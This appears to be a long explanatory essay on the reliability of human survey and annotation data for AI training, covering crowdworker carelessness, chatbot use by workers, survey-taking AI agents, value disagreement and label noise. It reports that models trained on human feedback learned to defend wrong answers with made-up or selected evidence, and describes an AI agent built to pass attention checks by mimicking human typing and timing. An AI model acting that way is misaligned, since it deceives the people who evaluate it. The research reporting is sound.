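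The 26% for Mechanical Turk counts only workers who met every part of the combined standard, so the share who read most of the questions was probably higher. Participants could fail no more than one of five attention checks, had to take at least three minutes, and had to leave any comment either blank or meaningful. They also needed a location that nobody else in the sample shared, and 47% of the Mechanical Turk workers failed this requirement. Finally, they must not have ticked a box saying that their own data were poor. Of the Mechanical Turk workers, 46% ticked it, though some may have done so without reading it.

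More recent evidence also points to differences between platforms rather than a general collapse in data quality. Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 people from ten platforms. Platforms with their own participant pools did better on nearly every measure than marketplaces that combine people from many suppliers. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, likewise found high-quality data on some platforms but not others.

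Data quality also fell on at least one platform besides Mechanical Turk. Douglas and colleagues cite research that found a decline after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic on Lucid, a marketplace that supplied the people in Mercer's survey. But 7% of the people in Mercer's data were habitual yes-sayers, close to the 8% in a similar Pew study published in 2023, so yes-saying at least was not rising quickly. In surveys that recruit people by random sampling, the share in 2023 was only 1–2%.

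### Workers who give the task to AI

A worker paid per task can also save time by asking a chatbot to do it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how many workers do this. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarize a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words. They expected this to take four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. A worker who pasted the abstract into ChatGPT and finished in one minute would earn $60 an hour.

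Veselovsky and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written before ChatGPT existed. It flagged 21 of 46 new summaries (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) when the researchers required near-certainty. The sample was so small that even the stricter figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 20% to 45%. The researchers had also chosen a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the result is a poor guide to tasks that need only a click.

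Their larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), recruited workers on Prolific instead. About a third of 168 workers appeared to have used AI for the same kind of summary. The researchers then divided another 720 workers into groups to test whether asking them not to use AI, or making the text harder to copy, reduced AI use. An estimated 27.6% of workers used AI when there were no restrictions. This fell to about 16% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI and also showed the text as an image or disabled copying and pasting.

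Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a language model was unreliable. Of 31 people the researchers had caught through strong evidence, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

The apparently AI-written summaries kept 40% of the key terms from the original, compared with 31% for the human ones, and workers who were asked directly not to use AI produced summaries with fewer key terms. This might satisfy a client who wants good summaries. But the AI summaries also resembled one another much more closely, and a client who pays to learn what people think gets chatbot output from several workers instead of their own views.

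The rate seems to have stayed near a third for writing tasks. In a 2024 sample from Prolific, 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions, according to a paper by the political scientist Sean Westwood. A 2026 review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, also puts reported use close to one third. Since many workers in the Prolific experiment did not admit to using AI, self-reports probably underestimate AI use.

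Human readers can miss AI-written answers. When Pew's coders first sorted respondents' written answers, they had no category for AI text, and they classed the answers that now look AI-written as relevant to the question. Pew later identified those answers by their formal style, but AI answers in a plainer style could still go undetected.

### AI agents that answer whole surveys

An AI agent can also complete a survey without a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one from OpenAI's o4-mini. It reads each page, answers as an invented person with a given age, income and education, and keeps track of its earlier answers to avoid contradicting them. It also imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and types its answers one key at a time, with mistakes and corrections.

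The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and LLMs the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. It would pass checks based on response time or repeated items just as easily, because it waits a plausible time before answering and keeps a record of its earlier answers. A perfect score on the usual checks is therefore no longer evidence that the respondent was human or paying attention.

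Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this shows what an agent can do when given a survey, not how many agents are earning money on platforms. To earn money there, an agent would have to open an account, build up a credible history and avoid systems that compare its device and behavior with other participants'. Two of the five co-authors have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction is sound.

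Researchers have reached different estimates of how common AI agents are. Gordon and colleagues' test flagged 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged responses were also poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned automated scripts rather than agents like Westwood's. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports much higher rates, with 6% to 41% of participants failing its tests across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people the researchers had checked in person.

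Each result has a weakness. Prolific funded Gordon and colleagues' study and supplied the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody outside Prolific could verify the results, because it hadn't made the detector available. The detector might also miss AI agents unlike the ones used to test it. In the study with the higher numbers, the people checked in person may have been more attentive than typical online workers, so if careless people often fail tests meant for AI, some of the 41% were people.

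Gordon thinks careless humans are a bigger problem than agents, and the large quality differences between platforms support this view. But he told Retraction Watch in April 2026 that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

### How AI use blurs the comparison

If some of the "human" labels come from AI, a test of models against people partly compares AI with AI. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of the labels from annotators who work unaided and 95% of those from annotators who use a chatbot. If a third of the annotators use one, the measured agreement will be about 78%, which overstates how closely the model matches human judgment.

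When annotators use a chatbot, people and models also look closer in quality than they are. Chatbot use raises the human average if the chatbot labels better than a hurried annotator, which hides part of the model's lead, and lowers it if the chatbot labels worse than an attentive annotator, which hides part of the model's shortfall.

The same could happen in blind ratings of moral advice. If a rater asks a chatbot which of two replies is better and submits its answer, the researchers will record that answer as a human judgment. Labels collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 largely avoid this problem, which is why Veselovsky and colleagues used older summaries as their examples of human writing.

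### From survey respondents to annotators

Most of these figures describe survey respondents and can't be read as error rates for annotators. A respondent typically sees a questionnaire once and may lie to qualify for it, while an annotator may apply the same guide to thousands of items. Annotators have more reason to be careful, because a developer who reviews their work can withhold future tasks. But the repetition makes their work more monotonous, and Douglas and colleagues note that people become less careful as surveys get longer.

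Veselovsky and colleagues' experiments are closer to annotation, because developers also pay people to write text. Their results suggest a risk for demonstrations in particular, since a chatbot saves more time for someone who has to write than for someone who only has to click. It can still save an annotator a lot of time if there is a lot to read first. Ranking nine replies of 200 words each means reading 1,800 words, which takes more than seven minutes before any comparison. At OpenAI, ranking nine replies yielded 36 preference labels, so one rushed ranking could add dozens of related errors to the data.

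Agreement rates don't show how much annotation work was careless. If every comparison had the same split, the 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's annotators could come from a fully attentive group divided 84 to 16, or from one in which attentive annotators divided 90 to 10 and 16% of the choices were random. OpenAI had screened and trained its contractors, so the first explanation may be closer to the truth, but the agreement rate can't confirm it. To find out, a developer would need to know how long annotators spent on each comparison and whether they answered some repeated ones consistently.

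Comparisons between groups of annotators suggest that conditions matter. For example, the trained Reddit coders in Skorski and Landowska's data agreed with one another more than the crowdworkers did. But the two groups labeled different texts, and training may have taught the coders a shared rule as well as made them more careful.

### Screening, pay and clearer instructions

The best evidence that screening works comes from CloudResearch, because it recruits from the same marketplace as Mechanical Turk. In Peer and colleagues' first experiment, which used no filters, the two had similarly low pass rates on attention checks, at 51% and 48%. With its filters on, CloudResearch did much better than Mechanical Turk in both the second experiment and Douglas and colleagues' survey. The marketplace therefore has many careful workers, and clients can find them. According to *Evaluating CloudResearch’s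 Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, the company had assessed about 165,000 workers and approved roughly 100,000.

Approval ratings are a poor substitute for this kind of vetting. Peer and colleagues found that the ratings did not predict quality, which makes sense if clients rarely reject careless work.

Vetting can also save money. Douglas and colleagues paid $4.36 for each Mechanical Turk participant who met their standard, compared with $2.00 on CloudResearch and $1.90 on Prolific. Celebi and colleagues recommend recruiting broadly for a first study and inviting only those who do well in it to the main study. Hakimi and colleagues similarly used a qualification test to screen their German crowdworkers.

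Evidence is mixed on whether higher pay improves data quality. Douglas and colleagues cite one study in which Mechanical Turk workers gave better data for higher pay, and an older one in which even workers paid one cent answered personality questions about as consistently as people surveyed in person. A higher rate per task may attract better workers, but it also increases the reward for rushing. An hourly rate would remove that reward but would give people a reason to work slowly.

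Some researchers blame their colleagues for much of the bad data. Webb and Tangney reported that only 2.6% of their Mechanical Turk participants gave usable data. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, replied that the figure was unusually low and that Webb and Tangney had overlooked much of the published advice on using the platform. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Sulik compared using unscreened Mechanical Turk data to drinking from a river fed by a sewer. He expects 5–10% of the data to be junk, depending on the platform.

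Poor instructions can make careful people look careless. In one attention check, Peer and colleagues gave participants a long paragraph about people who don't read instructions. It included instructions to answer "two" to the first of two questions about jobs and family, then add three and give the result as the second answer. In another task, participants read instructions to count the people in a picture as quickly as possible, then to report zero whatever they saw. They had to restate these instructions in their own words. Even on Prolific, about one in five summaries in this task and a simpler one were wrong, and some of the participants who got them wrong had probably read every word.

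Labeling guides can cause the same confusion. An annotator told only to pick the better reply to the daughter has to guess whether "better" means more honest, safer for the mother or kinder in tone. If the annotator favors honesty in the morning and safety when the same item is repeated in the afternoon, the contradiction will look like carelessness. Replacing the annotator wouldn't fix the problem, because the next one would have to make the same guess.

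## When annotators disagree because their values differ

Clearer instructions and more careful annotators would remove many contradictory labels, but not all. Suppose annotators are asked whether it is acceptable for a woman to tell her brother that their mother's savings are gone.

One worker skims the message and thinks the savings really are gone. He sees no lie, so he marks the plan acceptable. If someone showed him the line he missed, he would admit that he had judged the wrong case.

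Two other annotators read every word and agree on the facts. One thinks loyalty to a frightened mother matters more than honesty toward a brother who shouts, so she marks the lie acceptable. The other thinks honesty matters more and the mother should refuse the loans openly. They understand each other's reasons but keep their original labels.

In the first case, "better than the typical annotator" has a clear meaning. A model that notices the line is better, and even the worker who missed it would agree. In the second case, a better label could be one that more people share, one that the daughter would endorse on reflection, or one with stronger reasons behind it. A model could do well by one of these standards and badly by another. If moral questions have right answers, one of the two careful annotators is mistaken, but a developer can't show that annotator the mistake by pointing to a line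 she missed.

The two kinds of disagreement can be hard to tell apart. The annotator who favors honesty may not have pictured the brother's next visit, and might change her mind if someone described it. A practical test is whether two annotators still disagree after they have the same facts and have heard each other's reasons, though paid labeling rarely includes that conversation.

A model can also appear better than the typical annotator when nobody has made a mistake. If careful people split 60–40 on every item, two chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time.

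### What a majority label leaves out

A majority vote turns a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split into the same label, and it discards who was in the minority and why they disagreed. It therefore removes sincere minority views along with random mistakes.

With a small panel, luck also affects which view becomes the label. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) note in *DICES Dataset* that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. If 40% of people hold the minority view, it will be the majority view in about 32% of randomly drawn panels of five. The training data would then contain the same kind of case labeled both ways, with nothing to show that two groups of people disagreed.

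Aroyo and colleagues built a dataset that keeps each rater's answers along with their age group, gender and ethnicity. One part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each of 123 raters in the United States judged every conversation. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

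Among the remaining 104, which ethnic group agreed most internally depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on a measure of inter-rater reliability. White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when measured by the share of raters who chose their group's most popular answer. Neither measure shows how far one group's verdicts differed from another's.

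The raters' majority also disagreed with safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. These disagreements may not all be the raters' mistakes, because the experts came from the team that writes the rating guidelines, and some questions concerned company policy, such as whether the chatbot had promoted a brand. The experts probably know better whether a reply breaks the policy, but if the label is supposed to record what the public considers unsafe, it is harder to say that most of 104 people were wrong.

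Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere disagreement from rater error, a problem that agreement rates alone cannot solve.

### Values missing from the choices

Keeping every label does not help if all the answers shown reflect the same values. Suppose an annotator thinks the daughter should protect her mother, but all four replies advise honesty. The annotator can only choose the kindest of them, and the developer will record a preference for kind honesty.

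In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, tested how often this happens. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the four to represent two opposing values and a balance between them.

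The researchers focused on two dimensions from international research on values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. People varied widely within every country. Nearly all of the 21 models they tested favored secular and self-expressive values when answering in English. The researchers calculated that 59% of people were more traditional or more concerned with security than every model.

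Some of this spread may be chance, since each person's score on a dimension comes from about seven choices at most. Someone who clicked at random would also tend to score near the middle, which could add to the 59%. But chance in people's choices can't explain why the models' answers were so similar. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%, so the models could express other values but seldom did unless asked.

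The same problem affects PRISM, a dataset created to capture varied opinions. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), PRISM's respondents were 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, including census-representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods could not learn either dimension of values from PRISM's preference labels, because the answers people chose between were too similar.

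PRISM also asked people to describe in their own words how an AI should behave, so they weren't limited to a fixed set of answers. The replies averaged 40 words, and the typical participant finished the whole survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* therefore treats the replies as "top of mind" preferences rather than considered views.

Meta has since released a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons between deliberately varied answers. At least ten people labeled each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same set.

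### The same verdict for different reasons

Two judges can give the same label and still disagree about what matters. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* tests how often this happens with people and models. The researchers selected 500 short moral cases, and three annotators from a pool of five labeled each one. The models used the same answer forms as the annotators, giving a verdict on each case and, for three of the five types of case, choosing from a fixed list of reasons.

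Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority's verdict on 88.3–88.9% of cases. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time, which implies that all three annotators agreed on about 82% of cases. A judge who matched every unanimous verdict and flipped a coin on the rest would score about 91%, so the models' scores are weak evidence of how they handle cases on which people are split.

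The reasons matched much less often. In the table, "overlap" is the number of moral principles that both labelers chose, divided by the number that at least one chose.

| What they selected | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles behind excuses (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Main reason for judging an excuse (agreement) | 63% | 54% | 77% |
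| Reason for judging what someone deserves (agreement) | 73% | 65% | 76% |

Two people's reasons differed almost as much as a person's and a model's, so low overlap with people is weak evidence that models reason differently. Stronger evidence is that the models differed from people in a consistent direction. When people judged excuses, their most common main reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (38%). The leading models' most common main reason was that something was morally wrong (57%). Promise-keeping was the principle people cited most often for excuses (27%), and it appeared far less often in the models' reasons.

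In one case, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers that he isn't, because he stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected this excuse. Two of the annotators called it irrelevant, since stealing a car has nothing to do with how you pay a toll, while every model called it morally wrong.

This looks more like a misunderstanding of the question than a difference in values, because the task was to judge the excuse, not the theft. The mistake doesn't change the verdict here, but it could in another case. If the driver said he had borrowed the car, the excuse would be just as irrelevant, but a judge who had objected only to the theft might accept it.

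Other disagreements look more like differences in values. All three annotators thought someone who had sold a customer a nice truck deserved good publicity from that customer, but the leading models judged this unreasonable. The researchers suggest that people saw publicity as a fair return for a good deal, while the models required a more formal entitlement.

The five annotators shared a broadly Central European background, so another group might have given different reasons.

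### Choosing who gets a kidney

Decisions about scarce organs involve values that people weigh differently even when they know all the relevant facts. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices from earlier studies with those of nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each case described two patients who needed the same kidney.

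The first experiment used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependents, and ran each model 60 times. When only age or drinking differed, the models generally agreed with the human majority, favoring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less predictable about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favor the patient with fewer dependents.

In another experiment, 289 people compared eight patient profiles in every possible pairing. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank once a month or five times a day, and either had no other major health problems or had skin cancer in remission. People gave the most weight to age, but might still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Many models gave more weight to drinking. Some chose by a single factor regardless of the others. Both DeepSeek models consistently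 chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

A third comparison, with 150 people, included some cases where one patient had the stronger claim to a transplant in every respect. More than 90% of people typically agreed on these, and the models agreed with them. On cases designed to divide opinion, most models often disagreed with the majority of people about which patient to choose. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to time spent waiting.

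The models' answers were also far more uniform than people's. In the first experiment, 17.3% of people's choices went against the human majority, while the models departed from their own usual choice in only 0.2–6.2% of answers. This compares many people with repeated runs of one model, and one person asked 60 times might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that organizations would typically consult a single model repeatedly, so the range of that model's answers is what matters. The same applies to labeling, because a developer who used one of these models would get nearly unanimous labels on questions that divide people.

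Uniform answers did not always reflect a settled view. Reversing the order in which the two patients were described changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient in 36% of the pairs but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the cases, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but still much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with options such as "I need more information" made little difference overall.

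People can be undecided without having thought carefully. In Penn State's article on the research, Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), Hadi Hosseini suggests that people may be undecided because "they don't want to accept agency". But even when someone chooses a coin flip to avoid deciding, a developer can learn from that choice that the case is difficult, which a confident label would not show.

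Training on people's decisions helped only partly. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%. The models also started choosing the coin flip, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. They missed over 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the flip. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models' input included only the two patients' details, not who was deciding.

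### Who is entitled to decide

Suppose a model could judge better than most people which patients should get a kidney. Some people would still object to letting it choose, because having better reasons doesn't by itself entitle anyone to decide for others, just as being well informed doesn't entitle a voter to a second vote.

In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that you can have good reason to accept a decision you disagree with if you have grounds to think that whoever made it knows better, as with a surgeon, or if it came from a fair procedure, as with an election. They think either reason would be enough, but that AI systems trained on human judgments currently provide neither when reasonable people disagree. They define reasonable people as those whose moral outlook is coherent and compatible with basic liberal values such as individual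 rights and tolerance.

They compare moral judgment with face recognition. Researchers can check whether a system has identified a blurred face correctly, but not whether it is right about a contested moral case. Someone who suspects the annotators were prejudiced against old people therefore has no good reason to defer to the model's judgment.

Schuster and Kilov illustrate what a fair procedure would require by imagining a public divided over whether past substance abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list. If the question went to a referendum, the losing side would have a reason to accept the result, because everyone could debate the proposal and would know what their vote meant. If a developer instead trained a model on people's judgments of individual patients, nobody could know in advance what policy those judgments would produce.

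The argument applies to human annotators too. About 40 contractors helped train InstructGPT, and its users did not choose them as representatives. A larger and more varied group would reflect the public better. But Schuster and Kilov argue that even including everyone affected would not make the process legitimate, because participants still couldn't see how their answers shaped the model. The argument is therefore a poor reason to prefer annotators to AI. However, replacing annotators with AI could remove one of the few ways that opinions the developer didn't anticipate can reach the model.

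The developer chooses the annotators and writes their instructions, and the public has little confidence in developers. In a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

Some answers don't need public approval. The daughter can ignore a chatbot's advice or ask her aunt, but a patient can't ignore a decision about a kidney. Schuster and Kilov limit their argument to decisions that affect people across a whole society. The case is harder when a chatbot gives millions of people the same family advice. Each person can ignore it, but together they may absorb one view of what families owe each other.

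For decisions within the argument's scope, they suggest treating AI more like an unelected public health official. Elected bodies would oversee it indirectly, and it would have to give the reasons that actually guided its decision, in a form that people could challenge.

### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public how models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave.

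People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes drawn from the responses and deferred or rejected others.

The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the participants agreed with one another. OpenAI acknowledges that it may partly reflect GPT-5's earlier training on human preferences rather than the Model Spec. The company chose the prompts, and all participants had to read English.

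OpenAI's result is compatible with Meta's finding that models' values differ from those of most people. OpenAI tested how a model ranked answers when told to follow a written policy, while Meta looked at the values in models' default answers. A model could rank a religious reply highly but rarely write one itself.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same OpenAI survey to study why people preferred some answers to others. Participants rated criteria for a good reply and could add their own, which produced about 15,000 usable criteria for 986 prompts. The full dataset keeps conflicting criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context.

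A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. The researchers tested both versions on new answers. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, but the scores matched the participants' combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons. A gap like this is likely when people want different things, because averaging their rankings hides the differences.

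OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored well above 50% on the criteria, and Hitzig and colleagues conclude that the models largely agree with the people surveyed. They explain that on the shorter list, this means a model generally meets two of the four criteria, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

The shorter list can also favor one side of a disagreement. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs were. Under one of the four remaining criteria, the model should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Under another, it should not express personal opinions. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter list often reflects the dominant views among participants. A developer who trained a model on the shorter list would be choosing those views over others preserved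 in the full dataset.

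## Whether errors in human labels limit what a model can learn

Suppose annotators label 80% of a dataset correctly. Whether a model trained on their labels can be right more than 80% of the time depends on the kind of errors they make. The errors also limit testing. A developer who scores the model against the same labels will count some of its correct answers as mistakes, so the model can be better than its annotators without its score showing it.

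Both limits apply only to items where one answer really is better, for example because the other reply overlooks the brother's shouting.

### Random errors and the need for more data

Suppose a share p of attentive annotators would choose reply A, and carelessness reverses each recorded label with the same probability e. The share of recorded labels that favor A is then

e + (1 − 2e)p.

If 60% of attentive annotators prefer A and carelessness reverses 30% of the labels at random, 54% of the recorded labels still favor A. Labels contain no information if half of them are reversed, but below that rate the majority preference stays the same, so the best rule for predicting the noisy labels is also the best rule for predicting clean ones. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that neural networks can learn this rule with enough data.

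A model can outperform its annotators even with one label per item, because it in effect pools the labels of similar items. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) mentions a 1970 finding that a simple model trained to mimic experts' predictions could predict new cases better than the experts. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a generative model trained on one expert who sometimes answers at random outperforms that expert if the model sticks closely enough to its most likely answers.

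But the developer needs more labels. In the example, the majority's margin over 50% shrinks from ten points to four, so detecting it equally reliably takes roughly six times as many labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on 300,000 comparisons, with noise reversing 33.6% of the labels. Performance followed the same trend as with clean labels, though less tightly, and the theory predicts that trend only with more comparisons.

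A reward model trained on too few labels can memorize the mistakes in them instead of averaging them out. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that standard training rewards a model for fitting wrong labels as well as right ones. Random error can therefore limit a model in practice, even though more data would remove the limit.

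### Errors that annotators share

Pooling several labels for the same item also reduces random error. If five independent annotators are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. But suppose the shouting appears in one line of a two-page message, and 70% of annotators miss it and choose the wrong reply. Each annotator is right only 30% of the time, and the majority of five is right about 16% of the time.

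The table assumes that one item in ten is of this kind.

| Annotators per item | Majority correct on ordinary items | Majority correct on items most people misjudge | Majority correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 77% |
| 15 | 95% | 5% | 86% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The pooled labels never exceed 90% accuracy, however many annotators the developer hires. A model that learns only from these labels can't exceed 90% either. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that, in general, noise leaves the best classifier unchanged exactly when the correct label remains the most common one for every input.

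*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives a real example of pooling labels. Single labelers agreed with researchers on 72% of comparisons between summaries, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them on 77%. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so their labels were noisy too. If all errors were independent and equally likely on every item, the 72% and 73% rates would predict about 78% for the majority of three. The actual figure is close to that, so the labelers' disagreements with the researchers look mostly random. But this comparison could not detect mistakes that labelers and researchers shared, because those would count as agreement.

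### What a test can reveal

Suppose a model is right on a share a of yes-no items and the test's labels are right on a share q. If their errors are independent, the model will agree with the labels on a share

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

A model's score against human labels counts the items where both are right and the items where both are wrong and so match. With labels that are 80% accurate, a perfect model scores 80% and a model that is 90% accurate scores 74%. The perfect model still scores higher, but by six points instead of ten, and its score makes it look no better than the annotators.

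A model that shares the annotators' mistakes can score higher than a more accurate model. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, half of them at random and half because of a pattern, such as favoring the longer reply. A perfect model scores 80% against these labels. A model that copies the pattern and is otherwise right scores 90%, even though it is wrong on one item in ten, so a developer who picks the model with the higher score will pick the worse one.

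Tests with factual answers also contain label errors. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a 2021 audit that estimated an average label error rate of at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets. The audit also found that higher-capacity models reproduce systematic errors from their training labels. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked models' apparent mistakes by hand and found that, on most of the original benchmarks, the majority came from wrong labels or bad questions. Researchers can correct a wrong sum by redoing it, but rechecking a moral verdict requires another judgment that people could dispute.

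Xu and colleagues show that a test can sometimes establish that a model is more accurate than its annotators without a correct answer key. The annotators' average accuracy can be no higher than about the square root of their average agreement with one another. Annotators at OpenAI agreed 72.6% of the time, so their average accuracy was at most about 85%. A model's rate of agreement with the majority label is a minimum estimate of its accuracy, so a model that matched the majority on more than 85% of items would be more accurate than the average annotator.

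The moral cases in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* don't meet this standard. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.1% of the time, so their average accuracy could be as high as 94%, while the leading models matched the majority on about 89% of cases. The method also assumes that when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the mistake. This assumption fails if the model has learned the annotators' shared mistakes, and the model could then appear more accurate than the annotators by copying their errors. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who trained it, because success shows only that the model fits those labelers.

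### Noise in preference labels

Random errors also shrink the differences between a reward model's scores. A two-point lead normally means that annotators prefer the better answer 88% of the time. If carelessness reverses 20% of the labels, they will appear to prefer it only 73% of the time. The reward model will still score the better answer higher, but by one point instead of two.

Noise in human labels does little harm if it is the same everywhere, because the developer can rescale the reward model's scores. But annotators may make more mistakes about which answer is morally better than about which is tidier. The scores would then understate moral differences relative to differences in tidiness, and a neat reply that overlooks a morally important detail could outscore a plain one that mentions it.

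Developers have published agreement rates for several preference datasets. Ouyang and colleagues also measured agreement among a separate group of annotators who produced no training data and took no screening test. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, whose crowdworkers largely used their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, and researchers compared this with asking for one overall preference.

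| Data | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Annotators who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Separate, unscreened annotators | 77.3% |
| Summaries | Labelers | 72% |
| HH-RLHF | Researchers and crowdworkers | About 63% |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness | Crowdworkers | 69.0% |
| Safe RLHF, safety | Crowdworkers | 66.5% |
| Safe RLHF, one overall preference | Crowdworkers | 61.7% |

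If every comparison had a correct answer and all errors were independent and equally likely, 63% agreement would mean that each annotator was right about 75% of the time. But some of this disagreement is not error. In the Safe RLHF data, agreement was lowest when crowdworkers had to weigh helpfulness against safety themselves, and people can reasonably weigh them differently.

Pan and colleagues used software to estimate how many labels in public datasets are wrong. Among human-labeled datasets, it flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer. It flagged 6% in UltraFeedback, which an LLM labeled.

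These figures measure how often a trained model confidently predicts a different label from the one given, so they are not true error rates. The software flags labels that are hard to predict, including sincere minority opinions. Pan and colleagues also treat preference labels as scores for single answers, so a good answer that lost to an even better one may look mislabeled. The software is likely to miss shared mistakes, because they are easy to predict. UltraFeedback's low figure therefore shows that the LLM labeled consistently, but it could have made the same mistake throughout.

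Careless errors can also lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings. This reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing people at random would also reverse some close verdicts, but it would probably not move the averages that far. The inconsistent annotators' errors seem to have leaned the same way, so pooling the labels would not have removed them.

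### Which mistakes annotators share

A preference for longer answers is one likely source of shared error. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), always choosing the longer answer matches about 57% of the human labels in both Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers, and PRISM. Some longer answers are better, so only part of this preference is a mistake. The same paper describes research on confident-sounding answers, in which models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers by making up or selecting evidence more convincingly. People approved of the answers more, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

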